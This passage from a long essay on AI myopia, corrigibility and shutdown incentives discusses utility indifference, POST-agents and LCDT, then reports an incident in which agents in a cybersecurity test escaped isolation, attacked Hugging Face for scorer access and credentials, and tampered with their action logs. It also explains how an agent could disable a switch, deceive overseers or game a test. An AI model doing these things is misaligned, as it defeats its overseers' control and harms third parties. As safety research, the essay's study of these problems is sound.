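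One reply, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, is that AI systems will plausibly judge future states by their present values. Suppose our agent has to press a button at 11:59 to lose its goal at noon. At 11:59 it still wants trees, and it expects 100 more if it keeps the goal and none if it doesn't, so its present values favor leaving the button alone. This is a good answer for any agent that deliberately chooses its later goals while it still has its present ones. It is less clear that the reply covers an agent whose goal lapses without a choice, or one whose goal never extended beyond the present moment.

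### What the theorems assume about the agent

In these theorems, every agent that seeks power already cares about later outcomes. This comes from a discount factor above zero in Turner and colleagues' model, and in Tarsney's from defining utility functions over final outcomes and assuming that all rearrangements of the utilities are equally likely. A myopic traveller breaks the assumption about rearrangements. When they choose a train, they can value Ashby differently from the other three towns, because it is on a different line, but they must value Barton, Colby and Dalby equally, because the same train leads to all three. Swapping the values of Ashby and Barton would then make Barton's value differ from Colby's, which is impossible for a traveller who cares only about the next ride. Tarsney's theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent known to be myopic.

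Other partial agents do have a reason to change. A third traveller cares about the towns but plans badly, as if someone else would pick the next train at random at the junction. They compare Ashby with the average of the other three towns, so if the trains are equally comfortable, they also take the second train with a probability of only 1/2. If they reach the junction, they choose the best town there. On average, they end up with a town worth about 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the planner. Once this traveller notices the mistake, instrumental convergence gives them a reason to correct it.

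The myopic traveller also picks the best town if they happen to reach the junction, so they end up with a town worth 0.625 on average. That is worse than the bad planner's result, but the myopic traveller would have no reason to take the second train even if the junction led to 100 towns.

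## An agent with an off switch

An agent with work to finish has a reason to keep running, much as the travellers who cared about the towns had a reason to keep their options open. Its designers may want it to plan far ahead but ignore its influence on whether they shut it down. Unlike the myopic traveller, this agent would gain by its own standards from using the influence it ignores. If instrumental convergence ever turns partial agents into full ones, it should do so in this case.

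*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system lets them change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure any successors it builds are corrigible too. Demski classed corrigibility as partial agency, and in *Partial Agency* he hoped for a version of it that would be as natural for an agent as fitting beliefs to the world is for a predictor.

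Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent with no motive to resist, rather than one that wants to resist and can't. They therefore opposed simply adding a penalty for deception. An agent with a reason to deceive people would look for a way to do it that the penalty's wording doesn't cover, and they thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

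### Compensation for being shut down

The best-known attempt is utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system that might turn on people, and a guard ready to blow it up if it did. A clever system would first take control of the guard or the explosives. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is more likely to work. Armstrong's method changes the system's utility function so that the two outcomes of a chance event have the same expected value. If that event determines whether the explosives go off, the system has no reason to interfere with it. The designers need access to the utility function but don't have to understand what it favours.

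Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to an off switch. The agent takes an action a, and then its makers either press the switch or don't. Let N be the utility function for its normal work and S one that rewards shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the switch and S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

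Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and there is a 50% chance that its engineers will switch it off at noon. The robot can work normally, block the switch, or misbehave so that the engineers press the switch. It must give up one unit of work to block the switch or to misbehave.

| Action | Chance of a press | Value if nobody presses | Expected value if shutdown is worth 0 | Expected value if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected value with the correction f |
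|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Block the switch | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The robot blocks the switch if shutdown is worth too little and provokes the engineers if it is worth too much. Fixing the value of shutdown at 10 would make normal work the best choice, but only until the robot's prospects change. If a large order raised the value of the work to 30, blocking the switch would be worth 27.1 and working normally only 20. The correction instead changes with the robot's prospects, so the robot never gives up any work to make a press more or less likely.

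Soares and colleagues proved that until this robot learns whether anyone has pressed the switch, it acts exactly like a robot that maximizes N and believes nobody will press the switch. This causes two problems.

One is that the robot makes no preparations for shutdown. Suppose it writes the software for a forklift, and could save 0.01 units of work by leaving out the code that stops the forklift when someone presses the switch. S gives a proper shutdown 0 and a runaway forklift −1,000. With the code, the robot gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the switch. The robot leaves the code out because f then rises from 10 to 1,010.01, which gives the robot 10.01 even if the engineers press the switch and the forklift keeps going.

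The other problem is that the robot can gain by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose N gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the robot only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the switch after tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and the robot would receive the same 10 as compensation after tails. A robot that couldn't reach its own switch might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the switch.

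Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They considered the forklift problem harder, because it follows from the compensation itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires the agent to want to preserve the switch and its effects even if it can modify itself, a requirement the parcel robot doesn't meet.

Instrumental convergence gives the robot no reason to start caring about its survival, because the corrected utility function assigns the same utility whether or not it survives. Armstrong expected a self-improving system to keep the correction when it rewrote its goals, as long as nobody punished it for keeping it, but he warned that this was not guaranteed. The forklift shows that the switch can also stop working properly even if the robot's goals don't change.

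### When only the training is indifferent

Utility indifference requires a designer who can write the agent's utility function. If training produces the agent, the designer can control only what the training rewards. Demski warned in *Partial Agency* that a selection process that is indifferent to something can still produce agents that care about it.

For example, the engineers might discard every training run in which they pressed the switch, so that a shutdown never affects the robot's score. One robot pays no attention to the switch. Another wants to sort as many parcels as possible and would guard the switch if it saw a way to, but no opportunity arises in training. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the first robot over the second.

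*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about what such agents would do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. If the agent discounts the future little enough, swapping values, as Turner and colleagues did, turns any of these functions that favours shutdown in a new situation into an equally likely one that favours staying on. There is one such function for each state that the agent could keep returning to.

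Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, much as he objected to rearranging reward functions. Trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so he expects a system that has learned to honour requests to honour an unfamiliar request to shut down. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't answer Demski's warning, because training that ignores the off switch teaches a system nothing about the switch that it could apply to new cases.

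### Whether partial agents must be exploitable

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Thornley (2025) traces the problem to the agent's ability to rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent is neutral between a short run and a long one only when their values are exactly equal, so one extra parcel in the long run is enough to make it prefer the long run, and perhaps resist shutdown. Utility indifference tries to keep the two values equal. Thornley instead proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between a short run and a long one however good either becomes.

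The standard objection is Omohundro's argument that such an agent would be open to exploitation, so competition or its own reflection would lead it to complete its preferences. The argument works well against circular preferences, like those of his driver who kept circling between three cities. Suppose a robot prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a coin for each improvement. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it B, then C, then A again. The robot then has what it started with and three fewer coins. Philosophers call this a money pump.

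Incomplete preferences aren't circular. In Thornley's example, someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Having no preference here can't mean that the two flavours have equal value, because then both kinds of mint would be worth the same as pistachio and therefore the same as each other.

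Suppose the parcel robot could have a short run in which it sorts 4 parcels, a long run with 10, or a long run with 12. It prefers 12 parcels to 10 but has no preference between the short run and either long one. To exploit it, a trader would have to get it to swap the 12-parcel run for the short run, and then the short run for the 10-parcel run. Unlike the robot with circular preferences, this robot doesn't prefer what it would get in either swap, and it will refuse the first one if it doesn't trade between runs of different lengths.

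A robot that tossed a coin over each swap would be less safe, because it would accept both with probability 1/4 and end up two parcels worse off. The trader could then sell it the 12-parcel run again. But the robot can prevent this by remembering that it gave up 12 parcels and refusing any long run with fewer. Sticking to a plan in this way is called resolute choice. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present preference. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether a machine can do it.

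Thornley had argued more generally, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing this. The famous ones derive expected utility maximization from axioms that typically include completeness, so they can't show that an agent without complete preferences will choose a worse strategy.

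Critics answered that coherence theorems do exist and that Thornley had defined the term too narrowly. On their looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in a corresponding way. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proved a small example in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). He showed that in a world without chance, where only the final state matters, some policies can't be optimal for any values, except in the trivial case where every final state is equally good.

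The robot that won't trade between lengths has a policy of this kind. Suppose its choices are all optimal. It keeps the short run when offered 12 parcels, so the short run must be worth at least as much as the 12-parcel run. It keeps the 10-parcel run when offered the short one, so the 10-parcel run must be worth at least as much as the short run. But it also swaps 10 parcels for 12, so all three runs must have the same value. The theorem therefore shows that we can't describe the robot as maximizing any interesting value of its final state, but not that the robot gives up an option for one it likes less.

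### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had himself defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function, if it behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects, and keeps what it has when they disagree. (Thornley's agent chooses at random instead, because some choices don't include an obvious option of keeping what you have.)

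In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would want to change this arrangement. Suppose one member cares about parcels and another about battery charge. On half of all days, the committee can gain 10 parcels for one unit of charge, and on the other half, 10 units of charge for one parcel. One of them vetoes each trade, so the committee gains nothing. If they agreed in advance to accept both trades, the committee would gain an average of 9 parcels and 9 units of charge every two days. It would then act as if it had complete preferences and maximized the sum of parcels and charge.

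This is the strongest argument that an agent would complete its own preferences, because it doesn't depend on an outside exploiter. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also treats coherence as a pressure on agents. She was responding to Rohin Shah, who had denied that coherence arguments lead to goal-directed AI. Tarsney doubts the related claim that optimization will eliminate every agent vulnerable to sure losses.

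But completing its preferences need not make an agent care how long it runs. Suppose the parcel robot is equally likely to start with the 4-parcel short run or the 10-parcel long run. If it starts with the short run, someone offers to swap it for a long run with 12 parcels. If it starts with the long run, the offer is a short run with 6. A robot that refuses to trade between lengths gets either a short run with 4 parcels or a long run with 10. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever offer it receives, it gets either a long run with 12 or a short run with 6. Short and long runs are as likely as before, but each is two parcels better. The robot therefore has a reason to drop its rule against trading, even though it has none to make long runs more likely.

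### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls an agent's possible lives "trajectories" and measures their length by the number of steps before shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

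Thornley argues that this agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because it wouldn't give anything up to resist. He says a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, every length of run remains possible, and resisting only changes how likely each one is. He then assumes that agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between those outcomes. For example, if the spin of a wheel will decide which flavour of ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

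With some further conditions, this leads to a property that Thornley calls Neutrality. If one option is better than another given some run lengths and at least as good given all the others, the agent chooses it, even if the other option makes long runs more likely. He illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
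|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown even though its goal is badly wrong, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley's proof covers only cases in which resisting has a downside of this kind, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will allow shutdown when resisting has none.

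A stronger condition, Neutrality+, roughly requires the agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how its choice changes the probabilities of the different lengths. If the agent gives the two lengths in the table equal weight, allowing shutdown is worth 2 and resisting is worth 1. This is a stop-gradient on the agent's own survival. Thornley notes that such an agent's preferences are complete once it is deployed, so an argument for completing them doesn't by itself show that the agent would resist shutdown.

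The coin can still give the agent a reason to arrange its own early shutdown. Suppose the agent gives long runs a weight of 0.9 and can build an arm that shuts it down early after tails. Nearly all long runs would then follow heads and be worth 10, so building the arm would be worth about 9, compared with 5 for watching.

POST doesn't guarantee obedient successors either. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, an experimental paper on the proposal, one respondent conceded that a POST-agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough for each possible length. The respondent added that exact copies would also be neutral, and that people would probably notice new subagents because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. This offers some protection, but only if people watch for new agents and the agent would have to give something up to keep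 them secret.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method takes account of Demski's warning, because it rewards agents for varying the length of their runs instead of leaving length out of the score. The agent plays the same small game many times, and can't see or remember how long its earlier runs were. The more times it has already chosen a length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again. On the ith run, training multiplies the reward by λ^(n − (i − 1)/k), where λ is between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible lengths, and n is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length.

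Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. On its fifth attempt, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between the two. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can in that time.

A 2025 study tried the method only on very simple agents. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used it to train neural networks that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. They measured neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length of run, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often. On new grids, networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. In a single grid, a score of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time.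 For the length they chose, the networks also collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than ordinarily trained ones. Cullen and colleagues did not expect this and suggested that random choices kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written questions that offered a good and a bad run of each length. On new questions, the probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost always avoided the bad runs.

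A harder test used 500 questions unlike those in training. Each had the same structure as the paperclip example, so a model could raise its expected score by delaying shutdown but would score lower for any given length of time before shutdown. After training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

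These results show that training on simple choices between lengths can affect how a model treats the risk of shutdown. But the probabilities of 0.23 and 0.30 are far from the zero that Neutrality implies. In control questions, Qwen mostly responded to costs as intended, while Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. Part of what Llama learned may have been to avoid that kind of answer. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced the rate at which it influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%. The models chose among written options, so these experiments don't test an agent that has to find a way to resist during a long task.

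### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. On one of his grids, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect another coin. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

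The loss could be smaller in ordinary use, where the agent chooses between uncertain prospects and doesn't pick a length at random, but it would not disappear. A neutral delivery robot wouldn't spend a minute checking for traffic if the only benefit were a lower chance of destruction, because the check would leave it with less work done however long the robot survived.

Thorstad thinks a better remedy is an agent that cares what people want. His dog would rather keep what it found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent has reason to comply with an urgent request to shut down, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason. Such an agent wouldn't have to ignore its influence on the switch, because it wouldn't want to use that influence against people.

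This works only if the agent's values are roughly right. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain how best to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for cases like this, where the attempt to give an agent good values has failed. How much performance is worth giving up for POST depends on how likely that failure is.

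### Assuming that nobody will react

Another approach changes what the agent believes it can influence. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed LCDT, a version of causal decision theory in which the agent assumes that its action can't affect what any other agent decides. The agent forecasts what the others will do before comparing its options, and uses the same forecast for every option.

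Suppose the parcel robot can do 10 units of work but gets nothing if the engineers switch it off. It can give up one unit to tell them a lie that lowers the chance that they switch it off from 50% to 10%. An ordinary causal agent values the lie at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and honest work at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it lies. An LCDT agent assumes the chance is 50% in both cases. It values the lie at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and honest work at 5, so it does not lie.

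But the robot could also give up one unit of work to cut the wire between the switch and its motor. A wire isn't an agent, so under LCDT the robot counts this effect. Cutting the wire is worth 9, so the robot cuts it. LCDT removes the incentive to manipulate the engineers but not to disable their equipment.

The rule also requires a way to tell which parts of the world are agents. One defence of LCDT is that this is progress, because it makes specifying myopia no harder than specifying agency. That would help only if someone could specify agency well enough for the robot to apply the definition to a company, a dog or another computer program.

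A critic of the rule accepted that it removes the incentives it targets, but expected it to be too broken to be useful. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does can change how other agents behave, which causes problems when it creates or simulates them. If the parcel robot built a second robot, it would expect the second robot to behave the same way whatever program it wrote for it.

LCDT treats the agent's later self as another agent too. The robot therefore sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself to plan further ahead, since it believes its later decisions will be the same either way. Like the agent with absolute myopia, it would let a stranger rewrite its program for one coin.

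## Language models, from predicting text to carrying out long tasks

Nobody writes a language model's utility function or picks its decision theory. Developers choose how to train it, and the training determines which channels of influence pay. The first stage is next-word prediction. The model reads a huge amount of text and estimates the probability of each possible next word, with the same logarithmic loss as the Bayesian learner. (The units are really tokens, which can be words or parts of words.)

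### Two channels in next-word training

At each word, the model computes a long list of intermediate numbers. It uses them to predict the next word and can use them again at later words, so the numbers it computes at the fifth word can help it predict the twentieth.

Training uses this channel to adjust the calculation at an earlier word so that it reduces the loss at a later one. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the model's parameters as used at position i. The parameters are the same at every position, but we can count each use separately. Training adds up ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair with i ≤ j, and the terms with i < j make the adjustment for later words. If a calculation at the fifth word raises the loss there by 0.01 and lowers the loss at the twentieth by 0.05, training strengthens it.

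In this stage, the model can't make later words easier to predict by changing the text, because other people have already written it. For example, suppose 60% of the people who answer a question in the training data say "yes" and explain why in their own words, while 40% say "no" and stop. The text after "no" is much easier to predict, so a model whose goal was predictable text would always answer "no". But the model being trained has the lowest loss when it gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and giving "no" a higher probability would not change what people wrote after their answers.

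Unlike the bus company's forecaster, a model that learns from fixed text does not influence the questions it gets later. Once people publish what it writes, that text may end up in a later model's training data, but the first model's training does not reward it for that influence.

### Blocking the internal channel

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much models use the internal channel by training some of them without it. Their "myopic" training puts a stop-gradient on the intermediate numbers from earlier words. The model can still read those numbers, but the loss at a later word no longer adjusts the calculations that produced them. Under certain mathematical conditions, this training settles on parameters θ* that satisfy

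θ* = argmin Σ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ),

where the minimum is over θ, which stands for the parameters at the current word, and the earlier words keep θ*. This has the same form as Demski's example of the Nash equilibrium.

There are two possible explanations of why earlier calculations help later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the calculation that helps most with the current word also happens to help with later words. Only pre-caching requires the terms that myopic training removes.

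They first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers. With probability 1 − p, the right answer at each step is the number it has just read, and with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten numbers before that. A small network does best if it computes sin(10x) as it reads each number and stores the result. With p at 0.3, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. When p was only 0.01, a stored value had less than a 10% chance of ever being needed, but ordinary training still did much better, with a loss of 0.096 compared with 1.10.

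The result was different on real text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current word had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier words. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next word, but worse after that.

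Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the next word, using intermediate numbers from an ordinary model that had finished training. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later words raised the ordinary model's loss on the present word by only about 0.02. They concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small models do.

The same comparison showed a larger gap in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the larger gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. All the models tested are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is best read as a measurement of how the channel works, and the 0.12 as a historical figure.

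### Planning a rhyme

Later researchers looked inside larger models, often while the models wrote rhymes, because a poet has to think about the end of a line before reaching it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

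They found that patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words in the middle to fit. When they inserted patterns for unrelated words in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

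This is good evidence that the model can choose an ending and write toward it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They studied a simplified copy of the model, and they say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning of this kind with improvisation, in which a model picks each word as it comes and finds a rhyme only at the end. It counts a model as planning if something inside the model represents the future word early and affects the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) splits planning into forward planning, which forms a goal word, and backward planning, which picks earlier words that make the goal word more likely. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion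 parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a weaker pattern in the Qwen-3 models. Those with 8 to 14 billion parameters planned forward to a rhyme but showed little sign of strong backward planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. In the largest models of three families, activity at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 63% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were almost unaffected. Those two retrieved the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyming word, so they did not need a plan at the line break. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui could not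 predict the word eight places ahead from a model's activity any better than from word frequencies alone.

None of these studies shows that a model is optimizing for later words. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind is more likely to write "like a" beforehand, so guessing the poet's ending helps a model predict the next word. In principle, even myopic training could therefore produce a rhyme plan as a breadcrumb, a feature that helps predict the next word and also helps with later ones.

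### What training on whole tasks rewards

In a later stage, developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as repairing a program. The model writes its own text, runs commands, reads the results and gets a reward at the end. A policy gradient method then credits that reward to everything the model wrote.

This makes the second channel useful. If a model starts by writing tests for a program, and one of them exposes a bug an hour later, the final reward strengthens the decision to write tests. The same reward also strengthens any reward hacking that took several steps, which is why MONA blocks this channel.

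Training still credits an action only with reward from the same episode. Suppose an agent can leave notes for whichever agent works on the next task. Writing them lowers its own reward by 0.1, and reading them raises the next agent's reward by 0.5. Training weakens the habit of writing notes, because it credits the 0.5 to the actions of the agent that read them.

But the boundary can fail if the agents that read other agents' notes also tend to write their own. An agent that does both gains 0.4 compared with one that does neither, so training can strengthen the combined habit. A similar correlation led some of the simple learners in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues to cooperate. An agent that only read notes would gain 0.5, so such agents should eventually take over, but only if training produces some.

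### Long tasks and distant concerns

Models that train on long tasks can learn to complete them, but the length of task a model can complete measures its ability, not how far ahead it cares about results. For example, a builder who wants only the final payment may spend a year planning a house. Until the day of the payment, that builder may do exactly the same things as one who wants the house to stand for a century.

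A language model that gets its reward after three days gets credit for planning over those three days, but not for anything it does to affect the fourth. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that it needs an accurate model of its surroundings to succeed at long goals, but it can predict what will happen on the fourth day without caring about it. An agent can also care about the distant future but behave myopically in training, as Hubinger's far-sighted agent does.

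Longer tasks still matter for instrumental convergence. An agent with five minutes to answer a question has little use for more computers or someone else's password. If the task lasts three days, a resource acquired on the first morning can save the agent much more work than it took to get. The agent may therefore start to pursue the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed, even if none of its goals extend past the deadline.

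### How hard models try

Tests of goal-directedness mostly address a narrower question. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's willingness to use its abilities to reach a given goal. For example, a model that looks up prices correctly 95% of the time and adds them correctly 95% of the time should get about 90% of shopping bills right if it uses both abilities fully. If it gets only 60% right, the shortfall counts as a lack of goal-directedness. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

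Such a shortfall could also reflect a lack of ability, because combining two skills may itself be a skill. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined how consistently an agent pursues a goal when its surroundings change. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that had intermediate goals. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. The distraction might mean that the agent's goal depends partly on what a scene looks like, or it might be an ordinary mistake. The study warns that an agent that keeps failing may be unable to reach a goal rather than uninterested in it, so the study also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal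 activity.

Both studies measure how well a model pursues a goal within a task. A model could get a perfect score on either and have no preferences about what happens after the task ends.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provides better evidence about what recent agents want. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of single runs, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

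The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and began looking for a way to pass without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI programs label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

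| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or other runs. Nobody had asked the agents to collect credentials or infrastructure, but they sought both because these resources might help with almost any of the tasks, as instrumental convergence predicts. The goal behind this could be as short-term as a good score at the end of the run.

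The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. They did keep some limits. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Some agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, mostly to mislead the automated scorer.

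A desire for a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Others arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and one noted that it would never see this information. These agents were influencing what happened after the episode ended, at some risk to their own reward.

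Many of the volunteers gave up less than it seems, because they believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One with a large remaining budget judged its own utility to be "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. Suppose such an agent still has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would give 300 other agents one extra percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. It will volunteer if it cares about another agent's pass more than 1/300 as much as its own. An agent with better prospects proposed one kind of experiment but cancelled its own attempt shortly before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

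Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to live off the others' work. That is surprising if training rewarded each agent only for its own score, since by Demski's argument, free-riders should outdo helpers. The agents may have learned teamwork from text that people wrote about teams. Or training may have strengthened reading and writing on message boards together, as in the example of the notes. This second explanation is possible because OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Some agents may also have treated the others as copies whose choices would match their own, like the agents that refrained from pressing Xu and Hubinger's button.

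The counts deserve some caution because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, the 100 agents all joined in the same hour, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what actually caused its behavior. The agents on the board were also a small fraction of those OpenAI launched.

### Telling a full agent from a badly placed boundary

These agents may have been close to full agents, with goals that extended beyond the test. Or they may have been partial agents with a boundary in the wrong place, counting anything that might produce a passing score when OpenAI wanted them to count only solutions that used the intended route. Both descriptions fit most of what the agents did, because either kind of agent will look for resources, work for days and find channels that its designers overlooked, as long as these could improve the score. So we can't tell which kind an agent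 is from its ingenuity and persistence within a task.

To test whether an agent's concern stops at a suspected limit, such as the end of its episode, an experimenter would have to offer it a benefit beyond that limit. For example, the agent could give up one point of its own score to add B points to a later run in which it takes no part. If it counts only its own episode, it will refuse however large B is. If it gives later runs a weight of w, it will accept once wB is greater than 1. Raising B until the agent accepts would give an estimate of w, and repeating the offer with longer delays would show how far into the future its concern extends.

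The experimenter would also need to vary who benefits, because an agent that helps only copies of itself with the same task has a different boundary from one that helps anybody. Before interpreting a refusal, the experimenter should ask the agent to make the trade and check that it can, just as tests of goal-directedness first measure ability. Even then, a refusal would be weaker evidence than an acceptance, since a far-sighted agent might recognise the test and refuse on purpose.

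The sacrifices on the message board are the closest thing to such a trade in the current evidence. They count against the simplest version of the second description, in which each agent cares only about its own score. They don't establish the first description, because the agents gave up so little that even a slight concern for the others would explain it. Several also accepted the end of their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, although an agent devoted to the group might accept it too. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question by experiment because they had no access to the model most involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

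## What the cases share, and which definition fits them

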